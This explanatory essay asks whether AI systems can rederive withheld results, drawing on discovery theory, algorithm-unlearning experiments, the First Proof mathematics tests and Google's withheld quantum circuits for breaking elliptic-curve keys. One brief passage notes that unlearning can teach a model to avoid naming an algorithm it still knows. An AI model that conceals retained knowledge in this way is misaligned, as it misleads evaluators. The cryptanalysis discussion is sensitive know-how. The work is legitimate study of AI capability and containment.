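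The simplest form of the proof assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. As Das and Srivastava (2026) describe in *Innovation*, Kalai and Vempala also allowed a weaker condition, in which an unseen statement's chance of being true can exceed the average by a limited factor. Either condition fits facts about what someone ate for lunch better than it fits science, where public evidence often makes one unseen hypothesis far more likely than another.

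### Discoveries that fit neither class

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, argue that scientific discoveries are neither systematic nor arbitrary. Scientists often reach a discovery through a plausible guess rather than by deriving it from known rules, but the evidence has already made some guesses better than others. Uzunoglu and colleagues also show that under Kalai and Vempala's basic assumptions, a model has almost no chance of discovering anything, because a true unseen statement would look just like the far more numerous false ones.

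They therefore add a "frontier" of candidate statements. The training data make each candidate more plausible than noise but don't settle whether it is true. Its probability of being true lies between a lower limit, α, and an upper limit, β. A model that draws on this frontier will produce falsehoods along with discoveries. On average, it will produce one discovery for each falsehood if every candidate has a 50% chance of being true, and one discovery for every nine falsehoods if every candidate has a 10% chance.

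Two bounds connect a model's expected probability of stating a discovery to the share of training facts that appear exactly once. The upper bound is β times the sum of that share, the model's calibration error and a small allowance for sampling. The lower bound is the product of three factors: α, the fraction of the model's unseen statements that stay on the frontier, and the same share minus the calibration error and similar allowances. Both bounds rise with the share of once-seen facts, because many such facts suggest that the data have not yet covered the whole field.

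In the first experiment, on materials science, a model had to name an exact material from a set of chemical elements, some target properties and a description of a crystal's structure with the composition hidden. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of a public database, and the test used materials that first appeared in the September 2025 copy. The researchers built training sets of equal size in which the share of element combinations seen only once ranged from 0% to 100%. In the second experiment, on gene regulation, the model had to find the single edit to a stretch of DNA that would produce a specified level of activity in three cell types.

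In both fields, the models recovered more of the hidden answers as the share of examples they had seen only once rose. This pattern held for two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it. For gpt-oss-20b, it also held at three levels of reasoning effort in the materials task. The pattern remained when the researchers kept the variety of the training data constant. Training gpt-oss-20b on the same materials data three or five times eliminated the pattern and made the model's calibration worse.

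The effect was real but modest. With 16 attempts per question, gpt-oss-20b found 21.3% of the materials when no element combination appeared exactly once, and 27.8% when every combination did. Most of its success therefore did not depend on once-seen facts. The holder of a suppressed result also cannot use the bounds to judge how safe it is, because α and β are hard to estimate for a real field, as Uzunoglu and colleagues accept.

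A more useful result for containment came when the researchers gave the same model parts of a worked solution that another AI had written with access to the answer. The first quarter of the solution made no difference, but half of it raised the success rate from 27.8% to 56.4%, and all of it raised the rate to 97.3%. Partial leaks may likewise have little effect up to a point and a large effect beyond it, although one task is weak evidence for a general rule.

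The researchers counted an answer as a discovery when it matched the database, so they knew at once which of the 16 attempts was right. An outsider rederiving a suppressed result would have no such database to check against. With 16 candidate materials and no way to choose between them by calculation, the outsider would have to make and test them, so the last step would need new experimental data even if the model did everything before it.

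### The falling apple

Neither Kalai and Vempala nor Uzunoglu and colleagues ask how much an ideal reasoner could learn from very little data. The best-known argument that it could learn a great deal is a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. The pattern stops after a month and a half. By then it has delivered about 4.2 million bits, which turn out to be a single picture of another universe. The next picture comes ten years later. By the fifth, human physicists can predict almost exactly what they will see.

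Yudkowsky argued that people use evidence very inefficiently. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be directly considering general relativity by the third frame, though as "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis". He accepted that one more bit of evidence cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But he said a reasoner who could search every computable hypothesis, giving more weight to simpler ones, would be far closer to that limit than any physicist.

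titotal, the pen name of a computational physicist, replied in 2023 that the apple cannot support the conclusion. The frames do show objects speeding up as they fall. They don't show that masses attract each other, because the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. The correct explanation requires an unseen body vastly heavier than anything in the picture, which a preference for simple theories counts against.

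Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. To measure this kind of attraction in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish had to build a special balance with 160-kilogram weights and shield it from draughts. titotal also revealed that the essay's two pictures, one of an apple and one of grass, were computer graphics. The software that made them contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's, so a reasoner who deduced either theory from the pictures would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

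Yudkowsky and titotal agree that data carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. titotal's example is a 400-megapixel photograph taken in a dark room with the lens cap on. They disagree about how much the frames of an apple reveal about the deeper laws. The LessWrong wiki's summary of the story makes a smaller claim, that one or two frames would be enough for something like Galileo's law of constant acceleration. titotal accepts that a few frames would be enough for this.

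titotal's case is strongest against the claim that the apple would make general relativity likely. At webcam precision, Newton's and Einstein's theories predict the same fall, so the frames can't favour either one, and the ranking depends entirely on which theory the reasoner considered simpler beforehand. Yudkowsky's wording needs only that the reasoner would think of the theory. That is much easier, since a machine could list the equations of general relativity among millions of others without having any reason to trust them. Someone trying to rederive a dangerous result needs a reason to trust it, or a cheap way of testing many candidates.

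An AI system looking for a suppressed result would start from the published record of thousands of experiments, many of them designed to separate one theory from another, rather than from the apple. titotal makes the same point and adds that an AI with the same information could have reached the laws of physics far faster than people did, but not without the experiments. Resolving the dispute over the apple would therefore do little to protect any result whose necessary experiments have already been published.

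### Where new axioms come from

General relativity is a hard case because very little data pointed to it. Zahavy notes that Newton's theory was extremely accurate and physicists knew of only one anomaly, Mercury's orbit, which many attributed to an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. The starlight measurements that made Einstein famous came years after the theory. Zahavy concludes that the step from data to new axioms is neither induction nor deduction. Induction means finding patterns in data, and Newton's theory left hardly any error for a better pattern to remove. Deduction means working out what axioms imply, so it cannot produce the axioms themselves.

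Zahavy calls the missing step abduction, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's term for inventing an explanation for a surprising observation. Einstein, for example, imagined a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. Everything the physicist drops hits the floor just as it would on Earth, so Einstein proposed that acceleration and gravity are locally the same thing. Zahavy argues that current language models are "structurally incapable" of this step because they handle words about the physical world without any way to experience or simulate it. But he thinks a model given the physical assumptions Einstein had by 1915 could plausibly derive the rest.

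The historical part of this argument is more convincing than the claim about machines. Einstein's account supports the importance of the imagined box, but it does not show that simulating physical sensations is the only way to reach the same idea. Zahavy concedes that an AI could notice the conflict between Newton's theory and the theory of electromagnetism by searching the literature. He also accepts that existing puzzle tests require models to infer hidden rules from two to five examples. His claim therefore depends on the need for an imagined experiment, and he gives no test in which a model fails for lack of one.

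Even if Zahavy is right, his argument applies to fewer secrets than it seems to, because it concerns the first discovery of new axioms, and many suppressed results would follow from axioms that are already public. Public-key cryptography, for instance, required an inventive idea but no new law of nature. In mathematics, which needs no measurements, Uzunoglu and colleagues note that AI models contributed in 2026 to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about polynomials. A secret that does depend on a new axiom may still leak easily, because the axiom may fit in a sentence, and anyone who hears it can skip the hardest step.

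Zahavy and titotal seem to disagree about whether relativity needed data because they are describing different stages of its development. It did rest on careful measurements, as titotal says, including the constant speed of light and the fact that all bodies fall alike, which physicists had confirmed to about one part in a billion. Zahavy is right that once those measurements were public, physicists mainly lacked an idea, so by 1907 a government could not have suppressed relativity by restricting experiments.

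### Sorting a finding

The holder of a secret result can test which kind it is by listing the other answers a well-informed outsider might consider, then checking whether published facts rule out each one at the precision needed to use the result. If they rule out every alternative, the result is derivation-bound, and only the effort required to derive it protects it. If some alternatives remain, the outsider needs new data or has to guess.

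Einstein predicted in 1915 that starlight passing close to the Sun would bend by about 1.75 arcseconds, twice as much as a calculation based on Newton's theory gives. His theory's success in explaining Mercury's orbit favoured his figure, but no published observation ruled out the Newtonian one until astronomers photographed a solar eclipse in 1919. In 1916, therefore, establishing the amount of bending still required new data, although a single observation could settle it.

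The number of remaining candidates matters less than how efficiently an outsider can test them. If 1,000 equally likely candidates remain and each experiment can eliminate half of those left, about ten experiments are enough, compared with an average of about 500 if each experiment can test only one candidate. The barrier is then the resources and practical skill each experiment requires, though a good simulation can sometimes replace the experiment. An attacker doesn't need to distinguish between candidates that would serve their purpose equally well.

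People who already know the answer are poor judges here, because hindsight makes the public evidence seem to point towards it. A fairer test gives the evidence to people or AI systems that do not know the result and counts how many rival answers they cannot rule out. Even then, one successful derivation from public premises proves that a result is derivation-bound, but a failed attempt does not prove that it needs new data, because an untried derivation might succeed.

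## Tests in which AI had to rederive a withheld result

Testing whether a language model can rederive a known result is hard because the model has usually read the result already. Researchers have avoided this problem by making a model forget a result, asking for proofs that nobody has published, or training a model only on old text. These tests have controls that were missing when outsiders reproduced the quantum circuits Google had withheld. Most of the tests concern mathematics or computing, where reasoning alone can reach the answer, so they mainly test P2, the premise that a capable AI system can carry out the derivation.

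### Algorithms that models had to forget

In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) chose 20 classic algorithms that appear in every modern language model's training data. They included Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others, Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network, and Strassen's shortcut for multiplying large grids of numbers. Training a new model on text that never mentions the algorithm would be the cleanest test, but it would cost far too much, so they used unlearning, which other researchers have studied as a safeguard.

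For each algorithm, the researchers asked the model questions about it and had a second AI system judge the answers. They trained the model by rewarding only answers that were readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm. After training, between 90% and 96% of the answers to test questions revealed nothing, depending on the model.

The altered model then had to solve a programming problem that required the forgotten algorithm. It could run code and try again after a failure, with comments from a copy of itself. A solution passed only if it gave the right answers within a time limit, which the researchers set to match the speed of the forgotten algorithm. Each model made 128 attempts per algorithm at each of three levels of help: no hint, a high-level hint about the approach, and a step-by-step explanation in ordinary language. The table gives the share of the 20 algorithms that each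 model recovered at least once.

| Model | No hint | High-level hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 50% | 65% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 30% | 45% | 80% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 55% | 70% | 100% |

Without a hint, none of the three models ever recovered nine of the algorithms, including Strassen's. Difficulty explains most of this. On a scale used by a programming practice site, the models recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms rated 2 or 3, and none of the six rated 4 to 7. The one easy algorithm they did not recover was Moore's voting method, which finds the majority item in a list by keeping a single candidate and a running count. It takes only a few lines of code but is hard to think of. Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote it correctly in every attempt when given the step-by-step explanation, but failed every time with only the high-level hint.

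The step-by-step explanation is nearly the whole result, so the 100% scores show that the models could turn a description into code, not that they could rederive anything. The high-level hint is closer to a leaked idea, and it helped much less, with each model recovering three more algorithms.

Even the attempts without a hint included some help. One task told the model to invent a shortest-route algorithm whose running time grows no faster than the square of the size of the network, which revealed that such an algorithm exists and how fast it is. The experiment therefore did not measure what the models would find without being told that a result existed.

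### Why the recovery rates are hard to read

Unlearning can leave traces of an algorithm behind, which tends to make recovery look too easy. After Qwen3-4B-Thinking was trained to forget Dijkstra's algorithm, about 28% of its answers to test questions still revealed something about it, and it recovered the algorithm in 55.5% of attempts. The training also rewarded the model for not mentioning the algorithm, which a model can learn to do without losing the knowledge. Some of the recoveries may therefore be memories, so Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper limit on what the model could have invented.

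In a second experiment, the researchers left the models' knowledge intact and only stopped them from writing the algorithm's name or parts of it. The average recovery rate fell by 23 percentage points across four models, including two larger ones with 27 and 31 billion parameters. The drop suggests how much these models normally depend on memory, since the name seems to help them retrieve the rest of the algorithm.

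But unlearning can also damage a model's reasoning, which would make recovery look harder than it is. After Gemma-4-12B unlearned the inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform, a method used in file compression, its score on a mathematics competition fell from 82.2% to 45.6%. It never recovered the method without a hint, perhaps partly because it had become worse at mathematics. The damage was much smaller for the two Qwen models, so the upper limit is more believable for them.

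The size of the models matters more for containment than either of these errors. They have 4 to 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, and Zhao and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings extend to larger models. A frontier system may be able to reinvent an algorithm even if a small model fails to.

A finding of "never recovered" is also limited by the number of attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that fails 128 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 2%, and an outsider who made 1,000 attempts would then almost certainly succeed at least once. However, when Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Thinking feedback, it became more reliable at recovering algorithms it could already find but did not recover a larger number of them. Comments from a copy of the model raised its average recovery rate from 20.5% to 30.1%, and comments from a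 stronger model raised it to 36.6%, but it recovered ten of the 20 algorithms in all three conditions.

### Proofs that mathematicians held back

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, avoids the problems of unlearning by using results that no model can have had access to. Mathematicians contribute questions from their own research whose answers they have found but not published, and they keep their proofs private until the AI systems have finished. Each proof is briefly a suppressed result, although the question is public.

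For the first batch, in February 2026, the 11 organisers chose ten lemmas (smaller results on the way to a larger theorem) from their own unreleased papers. They posted the statements, kept the proofs encrypted, and gave anyone a week to prove them. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that the best public models proved two of the ten in the organisers' own tests. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* adds that the models had confidently produced proofs for all ten. Amateurs and mathematicians who linked several public models together solved only one more.

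AI companies reported higher scores from systems not available to the public. OpenAI used a model it was still training, and said at different times that at least five or at least six of its proofs were probably correct. Mathematicians soon found possible gaps in one of the six. Scientific American counted five apparently correct proofs from OpenAI and six from Aletheia, an AI agent built by Google DeepMind, though experts disagreed about one of Google's. Each company solved several problems that the other could not, and together they at least partly solved as many as eight.

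OpenAI's score is weaker evidence than the organisers' two out of ten, because people helped the model. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, on the blog siliconreckoner, quotes the company as saying that it used "limited human supervision" and sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful. The rules did not allow this. A mathematician who suggests retrying a fruitful-looking strategy gives the model a hint, even without knowing the proof. Google said that nobody had intervened in its attempts, but the organisers had no way to check.

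### The blind-graded batches

For the second batch, in June, the organisers ran every test themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. Contributors supplied problems with proofs of at most eight pages that had never appeared in public. They could discuss these with an AI system only through a service that kept no data. Each competing system had to rely on models that anyone could use and had 24 hours to answer all ten problems without human help. It could read published papers online. Thirty expert referees then graded the answers without knowing which system had written them, and at least two referees read each answer.

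The organisers had also screened out easy problems. They gave each candidate to several public models for up to 30 minutes, and those models solved none of the ten used in the test. They dropped one candidate because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a model's search found a paper from which the answer quickly followed. The scores therefore probably understate how many ordinary research lemmas the systems could prove.

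Four systems took part. The best was ProofCouncil, built by a team from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, in which OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did most of the work and could query other companies' models. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported that ProofCouncil got six or seven of the ten problems basically right, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone got four or five. The referees passed six of ProofCouncil's answers, including one that answered only part of the problem. Repeated server errors prevented ProofCouncil from answering a seventh problem, which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved by itself.

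The time a problem had taken its human solvers was a poor guide to whether AI could solve it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy reported working seriously for four to five months on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it for about $11, and the referees judged the proof essentially flawless. Larry Guth needed about two weeks, at a third of his working time, for a problem about stretching four-dimensional boxes, but no AI system made substantial progress on it. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer wrongly stated that one of Guth's earlier papers already contained the theorem, and ProofCouncil's answer, which cost $951, was rejected by the referees. Guth is a leading expert on the subject, so the problem might have taken anyone else much longer. Even so, people keeping a result secret cannot assume that AI will be unable to rederive it because it took them a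 long time to find.

Closeness to published work better predicted which problems the systems solved. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, said that the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature, either in subject or in the ideas of the proof (Castelvecchi 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). The clearest example is a problem about twisted strips of paper, contributed by Richard Schwartz. He had recently published a proof of a closely related conjecture that had been open for almost 50 years. He expected that a good graduate student who knew that proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't know it might need years. Three of the four systems solved it by adapting his published argument, two without citing him.

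The systems didn't only adapt existing proofs. On a problem about randomly disturbed heat flow, ProofCouncil found a correct argument that differed from the contributors' and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. The contributors had spent four or five weeks on the problem and had needed experts from two specialities. A single system could draw on both, which matters for containment because a government might otherwise expect a secret to be safe if few people have the right combination of knowledge.

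Scores had risen quickly by the third batch. First Proof (2026) tested five systems between 2 and 5 October on ten new problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages. ProofCouncil, now built mainly on newer models, answered nine correctly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used on its own, answered seven. Every problem was solved by at least one system. The organisers had started to deduct points for wrong answers, to give systems a reason to leave a problem blank.

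Costs fell over the same four months. One pass through all ten problems with OpenAI's model cost $117 in June and $36 in October, and ProofCouncil's cost fell from about $3,200 to $1,888. The problems differed between the two months, so the comparison is rough, but it still supports P3, the premise about falling prices, because the cheaper October run also solved more problems.

However, the one system built on an open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, made major errors in all ten answers and cost about $2,000 to run. The referees thought it less capable than the best model of December 2025. This was only one entry, and another team might have got better results from the same model. But if open-weight models typically lag this far behind, anyone who wanted to rederive a hard result in late 2026 usually had to rent a system from a company that could refuse them.

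### Models that have read only old books

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that needs no unlearning. A developer would train a model only on text written up to about 1911, then see whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The model could not have memorized the theory, because nobody had written it down by then. Success would also counter Zahavy's argument that language models cannot make the leap from data to new axioms.

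Several groups have trained models on old text, though not all of them did so for this test. Researchers at the University of Zurich and elsewhere built Ranke-4B, which has four billion parameters and includes a version whose training text stops at 1913. Machina Mirabilis was trained on text from before 1900, and Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters, was trained on text from before 1931. No published result from these models comes close to deriving relativity.

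Their failure is weak evidence about whether relativity follows from what physicists had published by 1911. Far less text survives from before 1911 than from the internet era, so a model trained only on old text is likely to reason worse than a modern one on any subject. Hassabis's test therefore removes both the answer and most of the material from which a model learns to reason. A developer could try to teach reasoning with mathematical exercises that contain no later physics, but would then have to show that the exercises did not reveal the theory.

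It is also hard to keep later writing out of the training text. A library may list a reprint with a modern introduction under the original date, and Talkie's developers found that the model contained information about some events after 1930. The question can leak the answer too. Someone who asks the model what would follow if gravity and acceleration were locally the same has supplied Einstein's most important idea.

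### Withheld findings outside mathematics

Two tests use published machine learning papers. AInstein reduces each conference paper to a problem statement and asks a model to propose a solution without looking anything up. FIRE-Bench gives an AI agent the research question from a recent paper, lets it design and run its own experiments, and compares its conclusions with the original ones. On FIRE-Bench, the strongest agents scored below 50 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed findings and false ones. Because the papers in both tests are public, later models may have read them. Researchers can remove that risk by inventing a physical law and asking the model to work it out from simulated measurements, but an invented law lacks the scientific literature that usually exists around a suppressed result.

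Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions from research that was still unpublished. The agents produced papers, which the original authors rejected. This standard is more demanding than matching a known answer, because a paper that contains the withheld finding can still fail for weak experiments or poor judgement. The rejections are therefore better evidence about the agents' ability as researchers than about whether a particular secret is safe.

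The best-known case in biology had no formal controls. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years finding out how certain pieces of DNA spread between very different species of bacteria. In early 2025, before publishing the answer, they put the question to Google's AI co-scientist, a group of AI agents that propose and criticise hypotheses. Within two days, its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that the DNA uses parts from several viruses that infect bacteria.

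Critics pointed out that a 2023 paper by members of the same group, which the system had access to, had already reported the key finding that this DNA takes parts from viruses. The remaining step was to suggest that the DNA could use parts from many kinds of virus. Penadés accepted that the pieces had been published separately, but credited the system with putting them together. The objection weakens the case as evidence of scientific originality but not as evidence about rederivation, because an outsider looking for a suppressed result would start from the same published pieces.

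The more serious weakness is that the system proposed several hypotheses, and Penadés could recognise the right one because his laboratory had already done the experiments. An outsider would have had to test the hypotheses, as with the candidate materials in Uzunoglu and colleagues' experiment.

### The 722 manuscripts

By October 2026, AI systems had also reportedly found results that no human had. In May, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In August, it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which contained ten results on long-standing open problems. According to a statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the computation to find all ten would have cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's public prices. In September, OpenAI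 announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model needed about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and check it.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If each group answers one problem, about 9% of the problems led to such results. The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and OpenAI said that for nearly every paper it had given one AI agent a single prompt.

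Many of these results lack independent verification. The strongest check available is a proof written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer confirm every step. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Soon after the release, mathematicians had not confirmed several of the most famous claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of fast approximate computation, and a result about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution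 of prime numbers.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the papers to be correct or fixable. But he told Scientific American, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, that people should treat claims about solving problems with one prompt as "unverified" until others can repeat them with the same model. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell which kinds of problem the model still can't solve, which is what someone trying to keep a result secret would most want to know.

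Even if a substantial minority of the papers turn out to be wrong, AI's mathematical ability has improved very fast. In February, public models could prove two of ten unpublished lemmas, each with a human proof of at most five pages. Eight months later, a company's internal model had produced computer-checked proofs of results that no mathematician had managed to prove. A test of rederivation in mathematics can therefore be out of date within months. Zhao and colleagues' results for small models are best read as a record of what such models could do without their memories.

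The advances also show how far a system can get by recombining published ideas. Scientific American reported that the key step in one of Astra's results combined ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". P1 and P2 together require only that the pieces are public and that a machine can combine them, although a critic could say that this makes the achievement smaller.

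The Navier–Stokes announcement also raised the problem of how to tell rederivation from a leak. Two mathematicians who had been working on the question, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. Infobae reports that the company denied it. Whatever happened in this case, people who discuss unfinished work with an AI system leave a record with the company that runs it. A government that found its secret in a model's output might not be able to tell whether the model had derived it or someone had typed it in. First Proof bans discussing its problems with ordinary AI services to rule out this kind of leak.

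### Who asks the question and who checks the answer

In nearly all of these tests, a person told the system what to look for. Schwartz's problem gave the exact number, the square root of three, and asked only for a proof that it was right. Other First Proof problems asked whether a claim was true, which was harder for the weakest system, built at Princeton, which twice tried to prove the wrong answer. Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can come up with interesting conjectures. People who suppress a result usually hide the question as well as the answer, so the tests probably overstate how easily an outsider with no hint would find the result.

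Hiding the question may not protect a result for long. Some questions in OpenAI's October release were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians doubted anyone at the company had thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself, and OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked. A user can also imitate an existence hint without knowing whether a result exists. According to thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, the company's prompt told the model that it was meant to solve the problem fully even if the problem was "open". An outsider could use the same wording for thousands of guesses about what a government might be hiding. This would take more work than following up a real hint, because most guesses would lead nowhere.

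The tests also differ in how hard the answers are to check. A computer can test a shortest-route algorithm in seconds, so someone looking for one can use a model that is wrong 99 times out of 100. Proofs written in ordinary mathematical language take much more work to check. In June, First Proof had 30 specialists meet for two days to grade 39 answers. Referees found that the AI systems often explained routine steps in detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of OpenAI's manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of those had a Lean proof.

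An outsider without the expertise to check a derivation may hold a correct one without knowing it, among many wrong ones that look just as convincing. In mathematics, Lean can do much of the checking, although someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. Most laboratory science has no equivalent. Penadés's group could recognize the AI co-scientist's first hypothesis as correct only because they had already done years of experiments.

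## Google's withheld quantum circuits and their reproduction

In March 2026, researchers at Google announced a result in code-breaking but kept the details secret. An outsider matched the result about two months later. The case is unusually well documented because the Google researchers, the outsider and a large group of later competitors all wrote about it.

The result concerns elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects web traffic, encrypted messages and most cryptocurrencies. The owner of a bitcoin has a private key, which is a secret number, and uses it to calculate a public key, which is a point on a curve. An ordinary computer would need about 2^128 steps to work back from the public key to the private one. A method that Peter Shor published in 1994 would make this practical on a large enough quantum computer, but nobody has built one yet.

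Most of the computation in Shor's method is point addition, which combines two points on the curve to give a third. A circuit (a sequence of basic quantum operations) that performs point addition with fewer resources therefore reduces the resources needed for the whole attack. Researchers measure these resources in logical qubits, which are error-corrected units of memory, and Toffoli gates, which are slow operations that largely determine the running time.

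### What Google disclosed

In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) announced on 31 March two circuits for breaking a 256-bit key. One needed fewer than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other fewer than 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. In the full paper, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) put the lowest gate count in earlier work at about 200 million. The design with that count used more than twice as many qubits as an alternative that needed over 100 billion gates. The team estimated that a machine with half a million physical qubits could run the new circuits in about 20 minutes, or about 9 if it did half of the work in advance.

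The Google team had published its earlier circuits for breaking RSA, another widely used system, in full. This time Babbush and colleagues withheld the circuits because they thought the risk of misuse had grown. They compared their decision to the usual delay before researchers publish a software flaw, and thought it was justified because replacing vulnerable cryptography takes much longer than fixing a program.

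Google still wanted to publish its estimates of the computing resources an attack would need. If cryptocurrency developers overestimated the machine required, they might put off changing their systems. But an unsupported claim could damage public confidence, which partly determines a cryptocurrency's value. Google therefore needed a way to prove its figures without showing the circuits. Babbush and Neven said they had engaged with the US government, and they urged other research teams to follow the same approach.

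### Proving that a secret circuit exists

Google's solution was to publish a zero-knowledge proof. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, a post by the security company Trail of Bits, gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers. A proof can show that the program ran correctly and produced 5 without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

In Google's proof, the secret input was a circuit and the program was a simulator that anyone could inspect. The simulator ran the circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checked every answer, and counted the qubits and gates. The proof showed that the team had two circuits that passed, one with at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and the other with at most 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million.

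The simulator generated the test inputs from the circuit itself to stop anyone from choosing easy ones, so any change to the circuit produced a new set. A circuit that failed on 1% of inputs would pass only about once in 2^131 attempts. One that failed on 0.2% would pass about once in 70 million, and a determined cheat could make that many attempts. This is a minor weakness because Shor's method tolerates occasional errors.

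The proof covered only a single point addition. The totals for a full attack follow from a standard formula that uses 28 additions, but the estimates of physical qubits and running time depend on assumptions about future hardware. In April, Trail of Bits used flaws in the proof software to forge a better score. Google fixed the flaws, which did not affect its scientific claim.

Babbush and colleagues acknowledged that the proof revealed that the circuits used ordinary reversible arithmetic and handled the key several bits at a time by looking up points in a table. Neither fact was surprising, since other recent designs did the same.

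The published scores were more useful to outsiders. Trail of Bits compared them with earlier designs and pointed to modular inversion, the main part of division, as the step that most needed improvement. A common inversion method would need 512 extra qubits to keep the calculation reversible, so a circuit based on it could be as small as Google's only if it avoided using those qubits. Trail of Bits did not work out how to do that, but it had narrowed the search within two weeks of the announcement.

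### Schrottenloher's reproduction

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson doubted from the start that the secret would last. He wrote in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* that once other groups knew a smaller circuit existed, they might soon find it too. A reader replied with a precedent from 2017, when researchers announced an attack on a conventional cryptographic system without giving the details, and someone else reconstructed it within a week.

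On 1 June, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published a matching design in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) and released his code. His smaller circuit used 1,192 qubits and about 2.4 million Toffoli gates, which is about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but around 10% fewer gates.

Point addition requires a division, which designers usually carry out with a version of Euclid's algorithm. The algorithm reduces one pair of numbers step by step while building up a second pair that contains the answer. A quantum computer cannot simply discard intermediate results, so handling both pairs together takes a lot of memory. Schrottenloher's circuit reduces the first pair alone, keeping a compact record of the choice made at each step, and then replays those choices on the second pair.

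He took this idea from an October 2025 paper by several members of the Google team, who had used it for polynomials in Decoded Quantum Interferometry, a quantum algorithm for optimisation problems. Schrottenloher applied it to the whole numbers used in elliptic-curve cryptography, which brought him close to Google's qubit count but left him with too many gates. He reduced the gate count by using approximate arithmetic and exploiting the special form of the prime number used in Bitcoin's curve. As far as he knew, nobody had described these last improvements before.

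The reproduction supports P1, since the result did follow from public premises. But it does not test P2, because a person did the derivation, and Schrottenloher's paper mentions no use of AI.

### Why Gidney expected the secret to fail

Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who found the original improvement, responded in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) on the day Schrottenloher's paper appeared. He wrote that he had made the discovery about a year earlier and had intended to publish it, but met "pushback on the wisdom of publishing". He thought it possible, though not likely, that quantum computers able to break codes would exist within years, in which case some companies would not replace their cryptography in time. The zero-knowledge proof was a compromise, and he admitted that he was easy to persuade because he had always wanted to publish one.

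He did not expect the secret to last the year, because the circuits contained the same adders, multipliers and table lookups as many others. Multiplication uses much of the computation in both point addition and the optimisation algorithm, so a better way to multiply in one would probably help with the other. "To keep one secret, you have to keep another," he wrote. By March the necessary technique had been public for about five months, in a paper about a different problem. He said anyone who read the team's earlier work could "put two and two together", and credited Schrottenloher with doing so.

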